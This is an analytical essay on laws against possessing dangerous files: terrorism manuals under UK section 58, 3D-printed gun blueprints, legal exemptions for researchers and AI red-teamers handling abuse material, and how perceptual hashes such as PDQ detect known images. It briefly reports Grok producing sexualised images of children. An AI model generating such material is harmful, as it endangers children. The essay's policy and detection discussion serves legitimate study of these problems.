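In May 2008 police arrested two men at the University of Nottingham over an al-Qaeda training manual. Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student researching terrorism, had downloaded it from a US government website and sent it to Hicham Yezza, a friend on the university's administrative staff. After the file turned up on Yezza's computer, the university called the police, who held both men for six days and released them without charge. Sabir later received £20,000 from Nottinghamshire Police in a settlement.

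Under the 2019 wording, Sabir would have a clear defence. Yezza was not doing the research himself, but he could say he kept the file to help with Sabir's. Both might still have spent the six days in custody, because police can arrest people on suspicion and check their explanations afterwards.

Police took an interest in Josh Walker, a student at Aberystwyth University, because he had fought against Islamic State with a Kurdish militia in Syria. When he returned in December 2016, officers searched his room and found a partial printout of a guide to making explosives and weapons. Prosecutors charged him under section 58 over the printout, but did not charge him over the fighting. Walker said he had made the printout for a student society's role-playing game about terrorism, and in October 2017 a jury acquitted him.

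The 2019 wording might not have helped Walker much, because a student game is arguably not academic research. He needed the general defence of reasonable excuse and a jury willing to accept it, and he waited ten months for the verdict. He was tried even though the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to every section 58 prosecution in England and Wales.

In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, then 17, murdered three children at a dance class in Southport and tried to murder ten other people. Police later found an al-Qaeda training manual among his files, apparently a version of the one in the Nottingham case. He pleaded guilty to possessing it and to the murders, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison with a minimum of 52 years.

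The authorities did not class the attack as terrorism because they had no proof that he was pursuing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. He could still be convicted under section 58, which requires no such proof. But the conviction made no practical difference to his punishment, and it came too late to protect anyone. The manual had also been on the computer of a man who was only helping a friend with research, so having it is weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

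### How often prosecutors use it

Section 58 cases are rare. The Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026) reports that ten people arrested in Great Britain in 2025 were charged under the section. Courts in England and Wales convicted ten people under it that year. The two groups may differ, because the Home Office counts charges by the date of arrest and convictions by the date the trial ended. Only disseminating terrorist publications led to more terrorism convictions, with 11. Five people were acquitted of terrorism-related offences, but section 58 was not the main charge in any of their cases.

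The figures understate how often prosecutors use the section, because the Home Office counts only the most serious offence in each case. Rudakubana's case, for example, would be counted under murder. The lack of acquittals could mean that prosecutors choose their cases carefully or that the offence is hard to defend against, and ten cases are too few to tell which.

Many of the defendants are very young. The Home Office's October 2026 edition of the same statistics records 46 arrests of people under 18 for terrorism-related activity in the year to June 2026, the second-highest figure since records began in 2001. Researchers at the University of Southampton list more than 60 people convicted of terrorism offences that they committed as children. About two-thirds of them had at least one conviction under section 58, and at least nine had no other conviction in the same case. The youngest of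 those nine was 13 when he committed the offence. Only one went straight into custody, and the others received suspended sentences, community orders or the youth equivalents.

### Early intervention and the merely curious

The one defendant who went into custody is also the best example of what the offence can achieve. In June 2025 police arrested a 17-year-old in Cwmbran, South Wales, who prosecutors said had talked about carrying out an attack like the one in Southport. He pleaded guilty to one count under section 58 and received a 14-month sentence.

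Planning a terrorist attack is a much more serious crime, but prosecutors have to prove that the person intended to commit terrorism or help someone else commit it. That is difficult when a teenager has violent fantasies but no clear ideology or settled plan. If he also has a manual, the police can arrest him without waiting for him to buy a knife. This is a strong argument for the offence, though it depends on somebody reporting him or the police finding the file some other way. The offence also uses the document as a proxy for the threat of violence, which is people's real concern.

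Jonathan Hall, a barrister, was until November 2026 the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who reports each year on how the terrorism laws are working. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026), Hall explains that prosecutors can use terrorism law wherever they find a terror manual, whatever the owner's motives. He sees a risk of "cognitive dissonance" when the state prosecutes people under terrorism legislation who are not really terrorists. After the Southport attack, he recommended a different approach, a new offence of preparing to kill two or more people, regardless of motive. Prosecutors would have to prove intention, so the offence would not catch someone who was merely curious, but it would also give the police less scope to act early.

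Hall also warns against reading too much into what people download. Hoarding violent material can be a sign of an obsession with violence, but it can also be related to autism, and he describes autism and poor mental health as "remarkably widespread" among terrorism offenders. He is discussing offences that require a terrorist motive, where prosecutors use such material to prove that motive. His warning seems even more important under section 58, where prosecutors do not have to prove a motive.

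In *(Un)reasonable excuses*, Dinesson (2022) argues for reforming section 58, partly because of how the law has treated autistic defendants. She compares a section 58 case with *R v Copeland* (2020), in which an autistic man had made small amounts of explosive at home. The Supreme Court held that experimenting for one's own education could be a "lawful object", which is a defence under the law on explosives. It is less clear how far curiosity counts as a reasonable excuse under section 58, though it would be odd if curiosity could excuse making an explosive but not reading about one.

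Defenders of the present law can reply that the police and courts use it with restraint. Ten convictions a year is very few compared with the number of people who must have looked at such documents, and Hall reports that he remains impressed by the care counter-terrorism police take. Courts also try to keep children out of prison. They gave a record 22 non-custodial sentences in terrorism cases in the year to March 2024, which Hall puts down to the number of children among the defendants. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds youth diversion orders, which allow a court to restrict what a young person does without convicting them.

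The law remains broad even when officials apply it with restraint, so people who have looked at a manual out of curiosity depend on prosecutors not to charge them. A conviction also has lasting effects even when the sentence is short. The teenager from Cwmbran will be subject to terrorist notification rules for ten years, which require offenders to keep the police informed of their address, phone numbers and bank details, among other things.

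Hall is also concerned about terrorism offences being copied into other areas of law. He notes that the government's Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill applied the idea of punishing possession of useful material to organised immigration crime, an example of what he calls terrorist offences "escaping the ranch". Section 58 has had specialist police, an independent reviewer and more than twenty years of court decisions to keep it in check. Hall points out that immigration crime has no equivalent reviewer.

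## Files for printing guns

A 3D printer builds objects, usually out of plastic, by following a digital file. With the right file, it can make a working gun or the parts of one, and the gun will have no serial number. Some laws punish people for having these files, others punish people for sharing them, and two American states plan to require printers that block them.

### Possessing the file

New South Wales has one of the plainest possession bans. Section 51F of its Firearms Act 1996, added in 2015, makes it an offence to possess a digital blueprint for making a firearm on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person meant to print anything. People with a licence to make the gun are exempt.

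Under the section, a person also possesses a blueprint if he controls a copy on somebody else's computer, even one outside the state, so a file in a foreign cloud account counts. English judges have had to work out whether such control is possession from general principles. Police have charged people under the section, usually alongside charges over guns, gun parts or printing equipment. The section matters most for a person who has the file but has made nothing, because printing a pistol is itself a serious crime.

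Singapore passed a similar law in 2021, banning unauthorised possession of a digital blueprint for a gun or a major gun part. Canada's 2023 Criminal Code amendments are narrower. They punish possessing or accessing such a file with up to ten years in prison, but only if the person does so in order to make or traffic weapons. Downloading a blueprint out of curiosity is not a crime under the amendments, so the file itself is not contraband in Canada.

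New York added a similar offence in 2026. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 265.10*, it is a misdemeanor to possess "digital firearm manufacturing code" with intent to make a weapon illegally, or with intent to distribute the code to someone in the state who lacks both a gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence. A person may send the code to an unlicensed friend if he reasonably believes that the friend will not misuse it. That exception does not extend to the possession offence, so the law, read literally, still bans him from keeping the file in order to send it.

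In Britain, the Firearms Act 1968 covers a gun regardless of how it was made, but at the end of 2025 the country still had no general ban on possessing files for printing guns. The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 makes it an offence to possess a template for printing gun parts in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion that someone will use it in serious crime. This offence resembles section 57 of the Terrorism Act more than a contraband ban. Section 58 of that Act is broader, and British courts have convicted people under it for possessing manuals on printing guns.

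The Canadian approach seems better than the Australian one. A gun file does no harm until somebody prints it, and people who plan to print one have often bought materials, printed test parts or discussed it with others, which gives prosecutors evidence of purpose. The Australian approach, like section 58, lets the police act on the file alone, but it exposes a film propmaker or a curious student to the same charge as a gun trafficker.

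### New Jersey's ban on sharing

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general demanded that Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes gun files, stop supplying them to the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and for some months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a firearm or component to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The offense is a second-degree crime, which in New Jersey normally carries five to ten years in prison.

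The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of their case. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, first asked whether the First Amendment applies to computer code at all, a question courts often skip. If it does not, the state does not need to justify its law under that amendment.

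Three earlier appeals had dealt with this question. *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) concerned a professor who needed a government licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. People write and read source code, but a computer needs it translated into object code. The Ninth Circuit held that the professor's source code was expressive, because cryptographers used such code to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. A dissenting judge called it a building tool. The court later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

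In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, whether or not anyone is using a particular piece of it to communicate. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to exchange ideas. What the code does when run would matter only when the court decided whether the government had a good enough reason to regulate it.

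*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was about a man who had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech when one programmer shares it with another, but upheld the law against him because the law targeted what the program could do.

Krause rejected the comparison with music. Nobody uses a score for a purely functional purpose, she reasoned, whereas some code only makes a machine do something, and code of that kind falls outside the First Amendment. To decide whether a particular use of code is covered, a court must look at:

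- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- what purpose it serves;
- what it communicates, if anything.

Krause pointed out that laws against ransomware are not unconstitutional just because ransomware is code. This is a weak objection to *Junger*, because a court could treat ransomware as speech and still find that the state has ample reason to ban it, much as the Second Circuit did with the DVD program. The practical difference is that the state must justify its law under *Junger*, whereas under the Third Circuit's test the publisher must first show that somebody is using the code to express or communicate ideas. That burden could also matter to people who publish AI model weights.

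### What the ruling left open

The Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files pass its test. The complaint listed many kinds of file, including plain-text documents about federal gun laws, which the New Jersey statute does not restrict. The challengers did not explain in it which files could program a printer, how people used them or what they conveyed. The trial judge had offered them a chance to add this information, but they declined.

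Both sides have oversimplified the result. Better pleadings might have prevented the dismissal, so *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026), by gun-control lawyers at Everytown Law, overstates the ruling. The new test is a substantive rule that will affect later cases, although the Second Amendment Foundation blamed the dismissal largely on "legal technicalities". A federal court in Florida adopted the test within two weeks and refused temporary relief in another dispute over code.

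That case appears in the challengers' appeal to the Supreme Court, Flores and Blackman's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Its main argument about speech is that the Third Circuit considered function too early. The petition also stresses that the files do not run by themselves, because making a gun from one takes further software, equipment, materials and human judgement. This is a fair point, and it makes a gun file more like a blueprint than a program. But a person has to understand an ordinary blueprint and do the work, while a printer does much of the work of making a gun from a file. Krause acknowledged that design files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code.

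The petition in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, is still pending before the U.S. Supreme Court. According to the docket, New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response and the state filed its opposition on November 25, 2026. Even if the justices take the case, they may not reach the question about code, because the petition also asks whether a court in Texas should have heard the dispute.

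The lawsuit concerns distribution, but the test could matter for possession too. The protection for private possession in *Stanley v. Georgia* depends on the First Amendment, so if a court found a gun file purely functional, its owner probably could not rely on that case.

The challengers also argued that the phrase "may be used" was too vague, since a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. The court answered that the offence depends on whether the file can program a printer to make a gun, whatever else people might do with it. A jury can decide this about one file after hearing from experts, but it is much harder to determine by machine for every file that people try to print.

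### Printers that refuse to print guns

New York was the first state to require 3D printers to screen files for guns, according to Everytown's *New York Shuts Down the Plastic Pipeline* (2026). The law, enacted in May 2026, bars a printer from starting any job until an algorithm has examined the file and determined that it would not produce a firearm or an illegal part. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) lists the illegal parts, which include unfinished frames and devices that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The law also covers computer-controlled machines that cut an object out of a block of material.

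New York's ban on selling 3D printers without blocking technology has not yet taken effect. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives a working group of specialists a year from its first meeting to recommend minimum standards, and a state agency then has nine months to turn them into rules. The ban starts a year after that, though licensed gunsmiths can still buy unblocked printers with the attorney general's approval. Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* puts the planned start in 2029. If the working group concludes that blocking is not feasible, the agency does not have to issue any rules until the group changes its mind.

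California's governor signed a similar bill, AB 2047, on September 26, 2026, after legislators had weakened it several times. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the bill's versions. Under an early version, the state's Department of Justice would have certified detection algorithms and checked each printer model. A later version let manufacturers vouch for their own printers and made it a crime to disable the blocking technology with intent to make guns.

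The final act drops the certification scheme and the new crime. Any requirements now depend on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. If ASTM publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue requirements, and a sales ban follows a year later. The department may let manufacturers certify their own products. If no standard exists by July 1, 2029, the department can stop looking for one. A standard published just before that date might not lead to a ban until 2032.

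Moms Demand Action's *California Assembly Passes Landmark Bill* (2026), which supports the bill, described it as requiring "existing technology". According to *California* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, 3D-printing professionals say that the technology does not exist and cannot be built. Both legislatures included a way out of the requirement in case the technology proves infeasible, which suggests that they were less sure of it than the supporters were.

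Part of the task is feasible, because software can compare a design with a library of known gun files. New York authorises one of its agencies to build such a library, including scans of guns that police have seized. Using the library to enforce the law gives more people copies of the files the law is meant to stop, although only printer manufacturers and certain experts have access and they may not pass the files on.

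But both laws require the algorithm to determine whether a file would produce a gun, which takes more than spotting known files. An object's shape does not always reveal its use. Fabbaloo, a 3D-printing trade publication, asks in *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) how software could tell a gun barrel from a tube, or a real weapon from a replica.

Even a small error rate would be a nuisance, because very few print jobs are for gun parts. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is for a gun part, and the software catches all of these but also blocks one innocent job in 1,000. It would then block about ten innocent jobs for every gun part. An earlier version of the California bill required "a high degree of accuracy", according to the California Legislature's analysis. The final act instead leaves the department to set performance standards.

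The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also objects on privacy grounds, and its *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) calls the required software surveillance. Whether that is fair depends on where the software checks designs. Software that runs entirely inside the printer need not send the design anywhere, but if it runs on a company's server, the company could receive a copy of everything its customers make, including unreleased products. New York defines the algorithm as "a software service", and neither that definition nor California's final act specifies where it must run or whether anyone may keep the designs. Legislators could meet much of this objection by requiring the check to stay on the device and forbidding any record of it.

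EFF also points out that people who want to print guns can build their own printers from widely available equipment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored the California bill, argues in *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026) that it will stop untraceable weapons "at the source, before they can harm our communities". The bill might well stop a teenager with a shop-bought printer, but a trafficker who makes guns for sale has a much stronger reason to find another machine.

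### Guns recovered and files still online

There is little evidence so far on whether any of these laws reduces gun crime. The most encouraging figures come from California, where police recovered 17 percent fewer "ghost guns" (guns without serial numbers) as crime guns in 2025 than in 2024, and 37 percent fewer than in 2021, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026).

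The drop in ghost guns came before the printer law, so the law cannot have caused it. California already allowed civil lawsuits against people who distribute gun files, but the figures do not isolate the effect of those lawsuits. Ghost guns also include weapons that people assemble from kits, which federal regulators restricted in 2022. Firearm homicides in California fell 19 percent in 2025, so the drop in ghost guns that year may just reflect a drop in gun violence.

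The totals also do not show the trend in printed guns. Everytown's *Leading the Way* (2026) reports that police across California are increasingly recovering printed guns and illegal gun parts. This could be happening despite the overall decline if printed guns are replacing some of those made from kits.

The files are still available. Defense Distributed resumed publishing them on its website in 2020. It now screens customers to exclude people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. New Jersey's law has therefore changed how one company does business, which a possession ban could not easily do to a publisher in Texas. But people had already downloaded the company's files millions of times, according to its lawyers, and the screening does not affect those copies.

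## Exemptions for investigators, researchers, journalists and model testers

Police have to look at abuse images to identify the children in them, and prosecutors have to do so to bring cases. Researchers, journalists and engineers who test AI models also sometimes have good reasons to handle contraband files. Legislators can allow for this in three ways, which carry very different legal risks for a cautious person.

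One kind of exemption is a defence that a person argues at trial, after she has done something the law prohibits. Even if she is confident of winning, the police may arrest her first, as they did the two men in Nottingham, so a university's lawyers may well tell her not to start the work.

Legislators can instead name the bodies that may hold the files, as Congress has partly done for NCMEC. Staff at those bodies face little legal risk if they stay within their role, but the exemption does not protect outsiders, however careful they are.

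Under advance authorisation, a researcher applies to an official, who can set conditions. If the official approves, the researcher knows what she may legally do before she handles any files. The drawbacks are delay and dependence on the official, who might be slow to approve a study likely to embarrass the government.

### British defences

A researcher charged with possession under section 160 would rely on the defence of "legitimate reason", which the statute does not define. The defendant in *Atkins*, the case about cached images, was a university lecturer who said he had been doing research. The Divisional Court held that research can be a legitimate reason, but that the central question is whether the person is a genuine researcher with no alternative to having the images or is using research as a pretence. It said courts are entitled to be sceptical of such claims, and upheld the magistrate's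 rejection of the lecturer's claim.

Few academics could pass that test, because most research on offenders, victims or the law can be done without the images. Section 58 is more lenient, since it lists academic research as a reasonable excuse.

The defence also does not cover making an image, which in English law includes downloading one. For years this left even a police officer who copied a suspect's disk without a clear statutory defence. Section 46 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 added a defence for a person who proves that making the image was necessary for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or for criminal proceedings. The word "necessary" probably excludes an academic whose findings might one day help the police.

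In 2004 the Crown Prosecution Service and the chief police officers signed a memorandum of understanding on how they would apply section 46. It is meant to reassure people who run computer networks and come across illegal images at work. Prosecutors consider how the person found the image, how quickly they reported it and whether they kept it secure. A network manager who follows the memorandum is unlikely to be prosecuted, but the memorandum is a statement of policy and cannot bind a court. It does not help members of the public who search for images on their own initiative.

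The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that has taken reports of CSAM from the public since 1996 and asks hosting companies to remove it. Its analysts view illegal images every working day. No statute exempts the charity by name, so they rely on section 46 and on the memorandum, which recognises the charity's role. This arrangement has lasted two decades, but it depends on prosecutors' view of the charity's work not changing.

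### Authorised testing in Britain

These defences fit AI testing badly. In "red teaming", an engineer tries to make a model produce something forbidden so that the developer can fix the weakness. If the forbidden output is CSAM, an engineer who finds a flaw has made an illegal image. The UK Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, described companies as "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, or at significant legal risk if they did. The second description is more accurate because an engineer could argue that the test was necessary to prevent crime, though few companies would want to be the first to try that argument in court.

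Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows a minister to make regulations creating a "technology testing defence" for people the minister has authorised. They must be testing whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it could create such material. The defence can cover making, distributing and possessing indecent photographs, possessing the AI models that the Act bans, and offences on extreme pornography and intimate images. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that the bill originally dealt only with CSAM. The government widened it, partly so that testers could check whether a model gives advice on grooming.

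The Act does not limit authorisation to particular kinds of organisation. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and the minister could also authorise government officials. The Act leaves most of the safeguards to the regulations, which may:

- attach conditions to an authorisation;
- let the minister suspend or withdraw it;
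- charge fees to recover the government's costs;
- make it a crime, punishable only by a fine, to break the conditions.

The government also promised to convene experts in AI and child safety to help design support for testers and protections against leaks. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they have no role in individual authorisations.

The power to make regulations took effect on 29 June 2026. The government does not appear to have made any by August, and nobody can use the defence until it does.

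The scheme should suit a large developer, which can afford the fees and wants certainty, but it may suit a doctoral student much less well. The scheme covers testing a technology, so a researcher who wanted to search a training dataset for illegal pictures would have to argue that the search was "in connection with" testing a model.

### Research and journalism in the United States

American federal law has no general exemption for research or journalism. The defence for people with fewer than three images does not help someone who needs to keep and study the images. Congress has given online platforms and NCMEC limited protection from liability for handling CSAM as part of the reporting system. They can lose this protection through intentional misconduct or recklessness, for example, and it does not cover universities.

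Larry Matthews, a radio journalist in Maryland, had reported on child pornography on the internet before he began trading images in chat rooms in 1996. He said he was researching a freelance article and had to trade images to win the traffickers' trust. The trial judge refused to let him put this defence to a jury, so he pleaded guilty to receiving and transmitting images, reserved his right to appeal, and received an 18-month sentence. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), the Fourth Circuit upheld the convictions, ruling that the First Amendment gave him no defence because the harm to the children did not depend on his reasons for trading the images.

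Matthews was a poor test case for journalists because he sent images as well as receiving them, which added directly to their circulation. But the ruling leaves even a more careful reporter with little defense. In Britain, she could at least argue to a jury that she had a legitimate reason.

The lack of an exemption has also exposed an expert witness to legal action. Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer who testified for defendants in child pornography cases, turned stock photographs of two real girls into sexual images to show courts how hard it was to tell real images from altered ones. He avoided charges through an agreement with prosecutors, but the girls' families sued him, and in 2012 the Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $300,000. The court had pointed out that he could have made his point without using real children. That is a reasonable answer to an expert witness, but it is less helpful to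 someone testing an AI model, who does not fully control what the model produces.

### The American debate over testing models

Testing AI models carries the same risk in the United States as in Britain. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes red teaming models with CSAM, "even simulated", as illegal in the US. That slightly overstates the law, because an image that shows no real child and is not obscene may be lawful, but a tester cannot know beforehand what the model will produce. The Seventh Circuit's decision in *Anderegg* would not help the tester either, because it protects only possession at home.

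Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer at Stanford, and her colleague Shelby Grossman studied the problem as part of a wider project on AI-generated CSAM that included interviews with 52 people. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* summarises the results. One of the main findings is that legal risk is hindering these tests at mainstream AI companies.

*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes one way companies can get around the problem. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools for detecting CSAM, relies on partners with permission to store and review the material. When one of its detection models performs badly, Thorn's engineers have to wait for the partners' feedback. They would do more red teaming themselves if they knew which parts of it were legally risky.

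Thorn also suggests an indirect test, in which developers check whether a model can depict both children and naked adults and, if so, assume that it can combine them. This can show that a model may be dangerous, but not whether its safeguards work. Removing pictures of children from the training data may not make a model safe. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about an experiment in which her team filtered out about 94 percent of the training pictures for one concept, such as children. The model could still produce a child wearing glasses. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that developers need to test the finished model.

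Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow federal statute protecting companies that test their models. She also suggests that the Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute them, similar to its 2022 policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. A letter would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it. Because federal law sets no time limit on prosecuting most CSAM offences, testers might then have to defend work they did years earlier, and their best argument would be the withdrawn letter.

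In April 2025, Arkansas's governor signed a law that bans realistic AI-generated CSAM but exempts some model testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences* (2025). The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) exempts online services for images they generate during good-faith "adversarial testing", if they test in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer. An academic who tested a model without the developer's cooperation would not qualify. The state exemption also cannot protect anyone from federal prosecution. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, published in April 2026, OpenAI asks states for a similar exemption, which would have the same weakness.

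Two bills in Congress would protect certain companies that handle CSAM. The PROACTIV AI Data Act would give limited protection to companies that follow official advice on screening their training data for known CSAM, according to the Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). It is for companies that collect the images by accident, so it would not obviously help someone who deliberately generates one. The other bill would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for the police, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The Senate passed that bill in May 2026, but the House had not yet voted on it when Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) recorded its progress.

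### Illegal images in training data

A study of LAION-5B, a dataset for training AI models, shows how much a researcher can do without an exemption. LAION, a German nonprofit, released the dataset in 2022. It contains captions and web addresses for nearly six billion pictures, which users have to download themselves.

In 2023 David Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, investigated whether any of the addresses led to CSAM. Opening them would have been legally dangerous, so he submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images, which reported matches without showing him the pictures. He started with entries that LAION's own software had scored as probably unsafe. He then used numerical descriptions of the pictures to find entries that resembled the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped to verify the results.

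Thiel reported 3,226 suspected entries in December 2023, about 1,000 of which outside organisations had confirmed. The true number was probably higher, because PhotoDNA recognises only known images and some of the links no longer worked. His method avoided the legal danger, but it relied on partners who could lawfully view the images. It would not work for testing an AI model, because the model's output is new and would not match a list of known images.

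LAION withdrew the dataset as the report came out. In August 2024 it released a new version that left out 2,236 links identified by child-protection organisations and Thiel. It could not delete the pictures, which were on other people's websites, or the copies its users had already made.

Users who had only the list of addresses did not have the images, but Thiel warned that anyone who had downloaded them probably had thousands of illegal ones. Under the English test in *Okoro*, a user who had downloaded the images possesses them. Before the report, he could probably have proved that he had no cause to suspect what some of them showed, but this would be much harder afterwards for anyone who had read the news. In the United States, it is unclear whether knowing that a collection contains some illegal images, without knowing which, would be enough to convict him.

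The safest response is to delete all the data, but that sets back a laboratory that has built its work on it. Deleting only the illegal pictures requires knowing which they are, and nobody can responsibly publish a list because it would also help people find them.

In December 2025, 404 Media reported that Google had suspended a developer's account after detecting CSAM in another dataset, a research collection called NudeNet. The developer, Mark Russo, was building an app to detect nude pictures and had uploaded the collection to his Google Drive. He alerted a child-protection organisation, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found more than 120 images of known victims in the collection, which academics had used for years. Google rejected his appeals and restored the account only after the reporter asked about it. Russo faced no reported charges, but he lost access to his email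 and business accounts. An exemption in criminal law would not have prevented this, because a company can close an account whether or not its owner has broken the law.

### The case against wide exemptions

Offenders would try to use a broad research exemption as cover. Mithani reports fears that some would pose as safety workers to generate images, and in 2000 the court in *Atkins* worried about people pretending to do research. The exemption would also give more people access to real images, and a victim may not feel much better knowing that the strangers viewing her abuse are researchers. Laboratories leak data, and the work can be distressing for the people who do it.

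Legal risk is also probably not the main reason some models are unsafe. After Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of children, Pfefferkorn wrote in the *New York Times* that current law deters companies from rigorous testing. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI has much interest in making its model safer. A company with little interest in safety might do little extra testing even if it had the immunity.

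These are good reasons not to exempt everyone who claims to be doing research, particularly with images of real children. They are weaker reasons to reject a narrow exemption for testers who generate synthetic images, record the result and delete the images. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, which would make it hard for impostors to qualify. That limit would also exclude independent researchers, who have less reason than the company to hide a bad result.

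Better testing methods may reduce the need for exemptions, but they would not remove it. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, announces a way to test models for harmful capabilities without generating any output. A tester who used it would make no illegal images, but she would still need a copy of the model. If someone had adapted that model to produce CSAM, Britain's new offence would make the copy illegal to possess, and she would need an authorisation or a defence to keep it.

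## Recognising a known image: cryptographic and perceptual hashes

David Thiel could search LAION-5B for abuse images without looking at any because other people had already examined those images and recorded a hash of each one, a short string calculated from the file. Most automated detection of CSAM works this way. A computer calculates a file's hash and looks for it in a hash list, a database of hashes of files that someone has already judged illegal. The software doesn't have to work out what a picture shows, and the company running it doesn't have to keep any illegal pictures.

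### Exact copies

A cryptographic hash changes completely if one bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common example, turns any file into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes the error rate as negligible.

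Police can therefore rely on these hashes to find exact copies on a seized disk, but the method usually fails once someone re-saves a picture. A JPEG file stores an approximation of a picture. A program that re-saves the file usually calculates a new approximation, so the bytes change even if nobody can see a difference. Messaging apps and social networks routinely re-save pictures to save space. The method has the same weakness with other files, including AI models.

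When software fails to recognise a copy of a known abuse image, a police officer may have to view it again. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, estimated that this happens hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian law enforcement alone.

### How PDQ compares pictures

A perceptual hash gives similar values to pictures that look alike. PDQ is the easiest one to explain, because Facebook, now Meta, released its code in August 2019, as it announced in Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). The software works in four steps:

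1. It shrinks the picture and discards the colour, leaving a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
2. It describes the grid as a mixture of wave patterns, using a calculation called the discrete cosine transform. Broad patterns capture gradual changes, such as a light sky above dark ground, and fine patterns capture details such as hair.
3. It keeps the weights of 256 broad patterns and ignores the finer ones, since re-saving a picture mostly affects fine detail.
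4. It finds the median of the 256 weights, then writes a 1 for each weight above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ, a number called the Hamming distance. It reports a match if the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold, often about 30. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, which flags pictures too plain to hash reliably.

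Suppose the software kept only eight weights, and for one photograph they were 9, 5, −3, 2, −7, −1, 6 and −4. The median is 0.5, so the hash is 11010010. Re-saving the photograph changes the fourth weight from 2 to 0 and the sixth from −1 to 1. The median stays the same, and the new hash, 11000110, differs from the original in two places. An unrelated picture might have the hash 10011001, which differs from the original in four places. With a threshold of 2, the software would match the re-saved copy and reject the unrelated picture.

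The hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared about 50 million random pairs of photographs from Flickr. The average PDQ distance was 128 bits out of 256, with a standard deviation of about 8, so a threshold of 30 is far below the normal range. The closest pair differed by only 10 bits, but those two photographs may well have been near-copies, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicates.

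### PhotoDNA

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and it has become the standard perceptual hash for detecting CSAM. Microsoft licenses it to technology companies and police forces but keeps its design details confidential. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues) reports that organisations must sign a non-disclosure agreement to get the software.

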